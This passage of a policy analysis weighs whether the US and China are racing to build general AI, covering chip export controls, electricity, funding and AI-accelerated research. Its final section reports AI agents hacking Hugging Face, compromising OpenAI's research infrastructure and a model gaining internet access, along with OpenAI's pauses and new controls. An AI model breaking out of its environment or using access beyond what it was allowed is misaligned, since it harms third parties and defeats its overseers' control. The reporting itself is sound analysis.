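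The same condition gives China some influence over American policy. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. The two leaders nevertheless set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). On 20 November, the day after another meeting, Trump said they had agreed to "some joint guardrails". Jacquesthibs notes that China's account of that meeting is short and adds little detail. If both governments adopted the same limits, Trump would lose his stated reason for refusing them.

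### Do American companies use China as an excuse?

Some critics think the real race is between American companies, which would keep competing even if every Chinese laboratory closed. In these critics' view, the companies talk about China to get what they want from the US government, especially lighter regulation.

There is good evidence that companies use competition with China to argue for policies they want. When the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan in March 2025, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws and for a right to train on copyrighted material. It warned that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American ones could not. The American Innovators Network, a lobby group for smaller technology companies, welcomed the finished plan and praised Trump for acting against "China's growing influence", according to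 a statement collected by the American Presidency Project.

Companies cite China to argue for opposite policies. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips in China, warns that export controls help Chinese chipmakers. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wants tighter controls. Both may believe their arguments, but each favors the policy that would increase its own sales.

However, a claim can serve a company's interests and still be true. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by months, and they are cheap. VandeHei reports that Chinese companies make five of the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers pay to use AI models. An American company that paused development for a year could lose customers to Chinese competitors as well as American ones.

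The events of September 2026 also fit badly with the idea that companies are misleading an otherwise cautious government. The company heads asked for a slowdown, and the president refused, citing China. David Sacks, his AI adviser, also defended minimal regulation that weekend. The company heads' request may have been self-interested, since a slowdown that bound every company would protect the positions of the leading ones. But by then officials no longer needed companies to make the China argument for them. The companies had helped persuade officials that the country was in a race, and could not easily change their minds once some of the companies wanted to slow down.

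The critics are therefore right that most of the speed comes from competition between American companies, which would drive rapid progress with or without China. They are less convincing about regulation, because fear of China gives the government its own reason not to restrain that competition.

### Whether either government accepts extra risk

The American government has removed some safeguards but has not ordered anyone to take risks. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, and the Action Plan directs agencies to reopen investigations and settlements that might burden AI companies. But the plan also recommends several safety measures, including research into how AI systems work and how to control them, government testing of frontier models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

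These measures mostly deal with misuse, spying and attack. They would not make a developer wait if its next model turned out to be hard to control. Trump's refusal in September to back a slowdown is better evidence of whether the United States is racing. The developers themselves had asked for extra time for safety work, and he turned them down, giving the lead over China as a reason. That comes close to accepting extra risk to be first, although he does not seem to think the risk is large.

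China's published policy puts more emphasis on supervision. The Five-Year Plan calls for stronger security assessments, registration of algorithms, and a system for managing risks throughout an AI model's life, including early warnings and emergency response. Xi compares AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, according to 央视网's *面对AI时代之问 习近平以三喻作答* (2026). China's industry minister said in March that AI must stay under human control.

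The practical effect of this is less clear. As aisafetychina observes, the plan names only data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy as dangers, and rules against deepfakes do little to prevent a loss of control over AI. Few Chinese developers publish safety tests. Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3 despite its strength in cyberattacks, and nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it. The commentary by 周 presents GLM-5.3's high score on a test of finding software flaws as an achievement.

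Releasing such a model is certainly risky, but the motive appears to differ from that of a race to general AI. Free models win users and help AI spread, which is the goal of AI Plus. A government that thought general AI was close and that the winner would take everything would probably tell its companies to keep their best work secret. Anthropic sees signs that some Chinese laboratories have started to keep theirs secret, which may be commercial caution or something more.

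### Could any other country compete?

No country other than the United States and China seems able to build frontier models on its own at present. VandeHei calls China America's only real competition in AI. The European Union has set up a 20 billion euro fund for very large AI data centres, and France has Mistral, which develops its own models. But 周 says that European companies are looking for openings mainly in applications and in software that organises work, and that Europe still depends on American capital and chips. Much of Google DeepMind is in Britain, but an American company owns it. These countries could still affect a race by supplying or withholding chips, equipment or electricity.

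### How the evidence fits the three tests

| Test | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Does the government aim at general AI? | Partly. It wants the most powerful AI, and many officials think in terms of AGI, but it has no public programme to build it. | Weakly. It is "exploring pathways" to general AI, while its targets concern adoption. |
| Is it speeding up because of its rival? | Yes, in part. Trump makes limits on AI conditional on staying close to or ahead of China, but companies would move fast anyway. | Yes for chips. The evidence for general AI is thin. |
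| Does it accept extra risk to be first? | Partly. It refused to back a slowdown and cited China, but it also tests frontier models. | Not clearly. Its developers take risks, though seemingly to win users. |

The United States therefore comes closer to racing than China does, but neither clearly passes all three tests. The two governments are in a strategic competition over AI as a whole, and the United States could start racing to build general AI with few changes in policy.

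The evidence fits the middle level of involvement, in which governments support companies but let them choose what to train. China's government guides its companies more closely than the US government does, but they also set their own research goals. Either country could have a secret state programme, though it would be hard to hide.

There are some signs of movement towards the highest level. According to 周, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has pushed leading AI companies to discuss placing about 5% of their shares in a vehicle that the government would choose. Trump has also set up a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence. A 5% stake would give the government a direct financial interest in American companies staying ahead, though it would not let the government run a laboratory.

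## Limits set by chips, electricity and money

A government racing to build general AI would need chips to train it on, electricity to run them and money to pay for both. China is mainly short of chips, while the United States is mainly short of sites with enough electricity to run them.

### From the lithography machine to the power line

Lithography machines use light to print circuits on silicon. The Dutch company ASML makes almost all of the advanced ones, according to Epoch AI. Chip factories use these machines to make processors. Nvidia designs its chips but relies on TSMC, in Taiwan, to produce them. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data fast enough to keep it running. Packaging joins the processor and memory into one unit, and a large data centre holds many thousands of these units.

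The times below are rough and vary a good deal between projects.

| Step | Who controls it | Time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | A year or more from order to delivery |
| Chip factories | Mainly TSMC; SMIC in China | Three to five years |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Two to three years |
| Packaging | Mainly TSMC | One to two years |
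| Data centres | Cloud and AI companies | One to three years |
| Grid connections | Utilities and their regulators | Two years to more than seven |

TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020, and volume production began there at the end of 2024. So a government could not quickly increase the total supply of chips, and could only get more by taking them from other users.

A shortage at one step can also waste capacity at another. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire cites an estimate of 2025 production at Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. By that estimate, Huawei could make up to 1.5 million pieces of processor silicon but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 AI chips because it lacked high-bandwidth memory. The United States had restricted exports of that memory in December 2024.

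### What American companies may sell to China

Export controls forbid the sale of certain goods abroad or require a licence for it. The American controls cover AI chips and the machines that make them, and also apply to foreign companies that use American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues the licences. It grades chips by total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, its leading chip in 2023, has a TPP of about 15,800.

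In October 2022 the United States banned sales to China of any chip as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited sales to most of the world. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) calculates that a country in the rule's middle tier could have imported about 50,000 H100s over three years, or up to twice that if it adopted American-style controls. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule. In April 2025 it halted sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. It allowed them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The government took 15% of the proceeds, according to the Washington Examiner.

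The United States loosened its export controls most for the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials have considered sales of the H200 and similar chips to China case by case since January 2026. The seller must show that American customers won't wait longer for their chips. Its shipments to China can't exceed half of what it ships to American users, and an independent American laboratory must test samples. BIS still presumes it will refuse licences for stronger chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of BIS pressed staff to approve sales faster.

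Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also get around the limits by renting chips, because American law controlled who could buy them but not who could use them over the internet. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that since 19 November exporters have needed a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parents access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H100s, a tiny fraction of a frontier developer's supply. Data centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or risk losing future supplies.

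The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. The commerce secretary saw a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent to those countries would end up elsewhere (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled since then (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *SemiAnalysis*). However, SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from home.

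### What China refuses to buy, and what it can refuse to sell

China's government also limits purchases of American chips. In August 2026 it let in the first Nvidia H200s under its own import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending in October, but it has since stopped shipping them and has not explained why.

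China refused the weaker H20 chip, which McGuire argued in December 2025 was almost certainly a tactic to get better ones. But China refused most of the better chips too, so it seems to want a domestic chip industry badly enough to slow its AI companies for a while. A government that expected a decisive race to end in two or three years would probably have taken the chips.

China can also withhold minerals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for tighter chip controls. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium. In April 2025 it restricted exports of some rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, and that October it greatly widened the restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).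 The restrictions helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. A truce has suspended the mineral ban and the October rare-earth controls, the latter until 10 January 2027.

The truce has survived the November chip rule so far. China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two presidents, but on 24 November it extended the pause on the mineral ban. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) quotes a Chinese scholar who says Beijing keeps a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington goes further.

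### How much computing power Huawei can make

In its May 2026 paper on the competition with China, Anthropic wrote that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. These figures match McGuire's, which he got by multiplying the performance of each company's planned chips by the number it might make. Huawei's percentage falls because Nvidia is making more chips each year and improving them faster than Huawei is. McGuire expected Nvidia's best chip to go from five times as powerful as Huawei's best in late 2025 to 17 times as powerful by late 2027.

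Despite its commercial interest in tighter controls, Anthropic chose the estimate more favourable to Huawei. The 4% and 2% figures assume that Huawei makes 2 million AI chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. In McGuire's middle case, Huawei makes half as many, and its share is under 3%, falling to 1% by 2027.

Sales so far are closer to the middle case. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, according to market research cited in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). At that pace it would ship just over 1.1 million for the year. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) still put Huawei's total compute at about 4% of Nvidia's, again matching the earlier figure. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* puts a year's output of Huawei's newest chips lower, at less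 than 1% of its American competitors' capacity. That estimate leaves out Huawei's older chips and includes American companies besides Nvidia, so it does not really contradict the others.

Huawei has since brought forward the training version of its next major chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months. McGuire had expected the Ascend 960 to be the first Huawei chip to beat the H200. But Huawei admits it can't make enough chips to meet demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

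None of these figures compares the two countries' total compute. Huawei had 28% of the Chinese AI chip market in the first half of 2026, and all Chinese chipmakers together now have more than half (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). In the United States, Google and Amazon also make large numbers of their own chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened China's access to American chips.

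### What a tenfold deficit is worth in time

If frontier developers use more compute every year, a country with less compute is in roughly the position they were in some time ago. The lag in years is

ln(deficit) / ln(yearly growth).

With a tenfold deficit and fourfold annual growth, the follower's lag is ln 10 / ln 4, or about 1.7 years. McGuire estimates that the largest training runs have grown 4.2-fold a year on average since 2018, which makes the lag 1.6 years. Faster growth shortens the lag because the leaders passed the follower's present level more recently.

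| Deficit | Lag at 4-fold growth | Lag at 4.2-fold growth | Lag at 5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 10 months | 9 months | 8 months |
| 10-fold | 20 months | 19 months | 17 months |
| 25-fold | 28 months | 27 months | 24 months |

The measured gap between the best Chinese and American models is only about three to seven months. With compute growing 4.2-fold a year, we would expect this gap if American developers had just 1.4 to 2.3 times as much compute as Chinese developers.

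Rented data centres account for part of the difference. King (2026) estimated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding more than 60% to China's AI compute. By the same formula, an extra 60% corresponds to ln 1.6 / ln 4.2 years, or about four months. Anthropic cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia.

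Smuggling may be worth more, but estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 advanced chips into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's AI compute. At the upper end of its range, smugglers had supplied most of the AI compute in China. If they had supplied half, they would have doubled China's compute, which is worth about six months. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that smuggled chips would provide only 7% of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and rented chips nearly a third.

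Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that the smuggled chips use more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts with its cooling, that is 750,000 to a million chips. Part of their evidence comes from customs records. China records importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan as Taiwan records exporting to China, because China counts where a server was made and Taiwan counts where it went first. The servers that arrived through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers. The records do not show which chips were inside, but at those prices many were probably for AI.

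Even on generous assumptions about how many chips they could rent and smuggle, Chinese developers would lag by about nine months. A technique that halves the compute a model needs shortens the lag by another six months, and followers can often read about it in a published paper. Discovering such techniques takes a lot of compute, much more than using them. Distillation saves Chinese developers further work.

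The formula also compares whole countries, although a single company builds each model. American developers use many of their chips to serve customers, and the rest are split among several competing laboratories. A Chinese company that put most of its chips into a single training run could come much closer to an American rival than one would expect from the national totals.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

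Anthropic's *2028* describes what might happen if the United States closed these routes and if it did not. In the first scenario, the United States has the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for, and China gets the abilities of 2028's American models only in 2029 or 2030. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Chinese companies also run cheap data centres around the world on older Chinese chips, which they can spare because they use American chips at home.

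To bring about the first scenario, Anthropic wants stricter action against smuggling, limits on the use of foreign data centres, and tighter controls on chipmaking machines and their maintenance. It also wants the government to promote exports of American AI. The November rule did much of what Anthropic had asked for on foreign data centres.

An 11-fold deficit gives a lag of about 20 months, so a lead of 12 to 24 months is plausible if Chinese developers learn almost nothing from American ones. But knowledge is much harder to stop than a shipment of servers, so a lead of about 12 months or less seems more likely, even if the chip controls work well.

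### Electricity

The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that the world's data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, about twice the 485 they used in 2025. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase. The agency expects slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging to hold growth back. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more data centres than the grids can now support, and some will never be built.

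China can add electricity much faster than the United States. In 2024 it installed roughly 430 gigawatts of new generating capacity, while the United States installed about 49. Much of China's new capacity was solar, which on average runs far below its full capacity, but the gap is still very large. China already generates about ten times as much electricity as the International Energy Agency expects all the world's data centres to use in 2030.

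China's cheap electricity partly makes up for its weaker chips. SMIC, the main Chinese chip factory operator, can't make circuits as fine as TSMC's, so its chips use more electricity for the same work, and a country with cheap power can afford to run them. But in McGuire's middle case, Huawei's output in 2027 is one hundredth of Nvidia's, and no amount of electricity would make up for that.

In the United States, data centres may increasingly have to wait for power, and local opposition may add to the delays. Companies can install their own gas turbines or build in countries with spare electricity. If neither is enough, the power shortage will slow the United States more than China, which would then catch up somewhat without making better chips.

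### Money

American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors in late 2025, according to McGuire. Goldman Sachs expected the ratio to reach nine to one by 2027. McGuire thinks Chinese companies spend less mainly because they can't get enough chips, so more money alone would not help them much.

American developers can still raise huge sums. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in November 2026, in the largest public offering on record. The International Energy Agency expects about $4 trillion of investment related to data centres by 2030.

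Revenue looks less secure. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. The Next Web put OpenAI's third-quarter revenue at $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion, so the company spent about two dollars for every dollar of revenue.

Training runs can't keep growing at this pace indefinitely. Suppose that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, while the largest training run needs 4.2 times as much. The cost of the largest run then triples every year. A run that costs $1 billion today would cost $81 billion in four years, as much as Anthropic raised in its record share sale. Companies would need either revenue that grew at a similar pace or investors willing to wait for a return.

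A lack of money is not slowing AI development much yet, but it could quite suddenly if investors lost confidence. That would hurt American companies most, because they have the most ambitious plans and depend on private money. China's government could keep funding its developers through a slump. The American government could do the same, and fear of losing the lead would give it a reason to.

### Whether chip controls slow the race or feed it

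Chip controls slow China's developers. DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint, and Anthropic quotes a Chinese cloud executive who said the effect of getting restricted American chips would be "huge, really huge". But slowing only the country that is behind does not delay general AI. The controls may even bring it slightly closer, since TSMC can make a limited number of chips, and those that don't go to China go mostly to American companies.

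Critics argue that the controls also fail in the long run. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI chips fell from about 90% before the controls to 34% in the first half of 2026. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that cutting off American chips pushes China to develop its own more effectively. The technology policy think tank ITIF (2025) agrees about chips but supports the controls on chipmaking machines, which China will find much harder to replace.

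The disagreement over chip sales to China depends largely on when general AI will arrive. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s would give China more compute in 2026 than its own factories could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. If general AI arrives within about three years, such sales could matter a great deal, and any new factories China builds in response to the controls would mostly open too late. If it takes ten years, a stronger Chinese chip industry could matter more than the chips China missed. The case for controlling chipmaking machines is strong on either timeline, because those controls do not give Huawei any customers.

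The export controls have also strengthened China's long-standing effort to do without foreign technology. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Chinese AI companies often have no choice now but to buy inferior domestic chips, which they had little reason to buy before the controls.

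So far this has been a race to make chips, not general AI. Beijing has responded to the controls with subsidies, import limits and threats over minerals, and it has left 600,000 powerful chips in storage. It might react very differently if it believed that general AI was close and would give the United States a decisive advantage. It would then see the controls as an attempt to keep China permanently weaker. China would also have less to lose from a war over Taiwan, because the controls would already have cut it off from TSMC's best chips.

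## Technical difficulty, failures of control and AI that does AI research

Even with enough chips, electricity and money, countries can't build general AI until researchers work out how. This technical difficulty slows every country, so unlike chip controls, it delays general AI without giving any country a lead. The remaining delay depends on how fast AI is improving at long tasks, including AI research.

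### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress with time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026 and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

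A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/27), or about 2.6 doublings, which is about nine and a half months at the current pace. A return to the earlier pace of one doubling every seven months, reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, would make the dates considerably later.

| Length of task | Date if horizons double every 3.6 months | Date if they double every 7 months |
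|---|---|---|
| A month of work (167 hours) | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| A year of work (2,000 hours) | October 2028 | Mid-2030 |

METR's tasks mostly involve software, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR also gave models work that calls for judgement. When it asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For the longest tasks, METR had to estimate how long a person would take. A model with a 27-hour horizon also fails half the tasks of that length, which is far too often for it to work unsupervised.

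The trend has held up well when outsiders reworked the numbers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks and found that this changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons themselves are less certain, because if the human times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as one person usually differs from another, the horizons would be 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, that would move the date when AI can do a month of work about four months earlier or later.

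Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that models had hardly more trouble with 30-minute tasks than with two-minute ones. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This made some of the early growth in time horizons easy, but the best models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025.

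More importantly, the trend may not hold outside software. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have improved models in those fields mainly with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This works best when a computer can score the answers. A choice of research direction is much harder to score because it may take a year to prove right or wrong.

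### How much AI research AI already does

In the November instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would have taken a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents did best at checking on training runs, succeeding 79% of the time, and failed about 75% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

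These percentages cover only the work that researchers chose to hand over. According to OpenAI's September instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026), the company counted successes earlier in the year by having an AI classifier judge each session and excluding those with an uncertain outcome. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. The company also reported 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, which measures how much researchers use agents but not how much they benefit from them.

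Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) also reports the 26% figure. People supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models did the rating. The estimate therefore doesn't show that the company could do without 26% of its researchers, or that its research was going 26% faster.

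METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing researchers and studying internal data, to estimate how fast the company was improving its models. They concluded that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that the same analysis gives a speed-up of only 1.4 times when it includes every developer's models.

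Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was removing information that could speed up other developers. METR had seen the redacted evidence and was able to publish its main conclusions, so its estimate deserves more weight than a company's own, though it covers only one company over one year.

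### Why ten times the labour gives twice the progress

Suppose AI did 26% of research instantly and the rest took as long as before. A project that used to take 100 days would take 74, so research would go 1/(1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half the work instantly to double the speed, and 90% to make research ten times as fast. As AI does more of the work, the tasks it can't do take up a growing share of the remaining time.

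METR's estimate is higher than 1.35 because Claude also speeds up the research that people lead. If it doubled their speed on that 74% of the work, a 100-day project would take 37 days, and research would go 2.7 times as fast.

Experiments are harder to speed up than researchers' own work. Testing an idea may occupy thousands of chips for days, however quickly an agent wrote the code. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much this matters. Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to its assessment.

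In a simplified version of the calculation, half of progress comes from adding compute and half from better methods. If compute keeps growing as before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Finding better methods takes labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally and experimental compute stays fixed, improving methods three times as fast requires nine times as much labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put the boost they get from AI at about 12 times.

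By the same arithmetic, quadrupling the rate of progress would take 49 times as much labour. This strongly limits how much extra labour can speed up research, especially in a country that is short of chips, because both the experiments and the AI agents need them. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher now uses $2,400 of AI a day, or about $600,000 in a working year.

Judgement is the other limit. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what its agents wrote, and that people still decided which ideas to pursue. More code does not help much if good ideas are scarce. In a discussion of an analysis by Kwa, who works at METR, one participant said that developers at a software company could test more product ideas as a result, but found good ones about as often as before.

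### Will the bottlenecks last?

The best argument that bottlenecks won't stop AI research from accelerating is that they haven't so far. Some economists had expected a shortage of compute for experiments to cancel out most of the benefit of extra labour. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strong form of that view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as having found no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

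AI labour can also grow faster than human labour. A company needs years to hire and train ten times as many researchers, but it can run ten times as many copies of a model as soon as it has the chips, and the next model makes every copy better. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Judgement seems to be improving too. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a next step as good as a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. According to The Next Web, Claude did so 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But choosing the next step in somebody else's project is much easier than inventing a project worth doing, and METR's staff found no useful work of the second kind seven months later.

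Davidson still considers runaway progress far from inevitable. Compute could become a bottleneck later, once agents have tried everything that small experiments can test. Some methods may also work only in very large models, so discovering them would require a very large training run. This seems the most likely way for limited compute to slow the acceleration, though research would still move faster than it did in 2024.

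### When general AI might arrive

Forecasters have recently moved their predicted dates earlier. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, had since become less sure, and in August 2026 he gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. A company with such an AI would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. After METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

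A superhuman AI researcher might be poor at law or medicine, so it would not necessarily be general AI, but it could help general AI arrive sooner. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Hassabis estimates that general AI itself is two to three years away. The experts who estimated in 2023 that it had a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 did so before the past three years' progress.

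Most forecasts of AI progress have been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions from the previous 18 months. The public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Only company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. What they promised in six months usually took between six and 18. Todd predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

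The AI Futures Project instead overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later revised to 75%. The group has also changed its forecasts often. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explained why Kokotajlo's date for AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Forecasts that change this quickly mostly follow the latest evidence, and one strong report can move all of them together.

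*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the best case for longer timelines. Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and a definite answer, while real work seldom does. Naam therefore compared METR-style estimates with what agents achieved inside companies. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates for the same models were 33 times too long for work at OpenAI and 41 times too long at Google. The best models should have managed tasks of nearly 27 hours by September 2026. Naam's ratios imply that OpenAI's agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

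The comparison leaves out Anthropic, which may be ahead and publishes less data. Some of the tasks that researchers hand over may also be impossible, yet still count as failures. But these problems would have to be enormous to explain a 33-fold difference. Naam gives good reason not to read a 27-hour horizon as the ability to do any 27-hour job. The case for slow improvement is less convincing, since the success rate of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

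General AI by 2028 is therefore a serious possibility that a government should plan for but cannot count on. If AI's performance on real work stays as far behind its benchmark results as Naam finds, general AI could easily take until the 2030s.

### When agents got out of control

Developers may also stop if their own systems frighten them. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR later investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. OpenAI also discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and on 20 July it temporarily shut down the service that provided isolated computing environments for training.

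OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and announced the pause in August. Its engineers used the time to strengthen the research systems and extend monitoring. On 7 August, early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities led to further restrictions.

In the week after 7 August, OpenAI's researchers cut the chips they used for training Astra-class models by 59% but used 17% more for other models. The increase made up for about 85% of the cut, so by these figures total use in the training OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2%. The restrictions held back one dangerous model far more than they held back the company, and OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in September.

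Within weeks, OpenAI paused a second time after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

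The pauses lasted about 25 days in total and applied only to OpenAI. Even if OpenAI had lost all of that time, the delay would equal about a quarter of the three-month gap between the best closed models and the best Chinese open-weight model. Still, a leading company stopped work on its best models while rivals were close behind, which no team did for safety's sake in the 43 Intelligence Rising games. The players had only been told of a danger, whereas OpenAI's staff had watched their own agents break into things.

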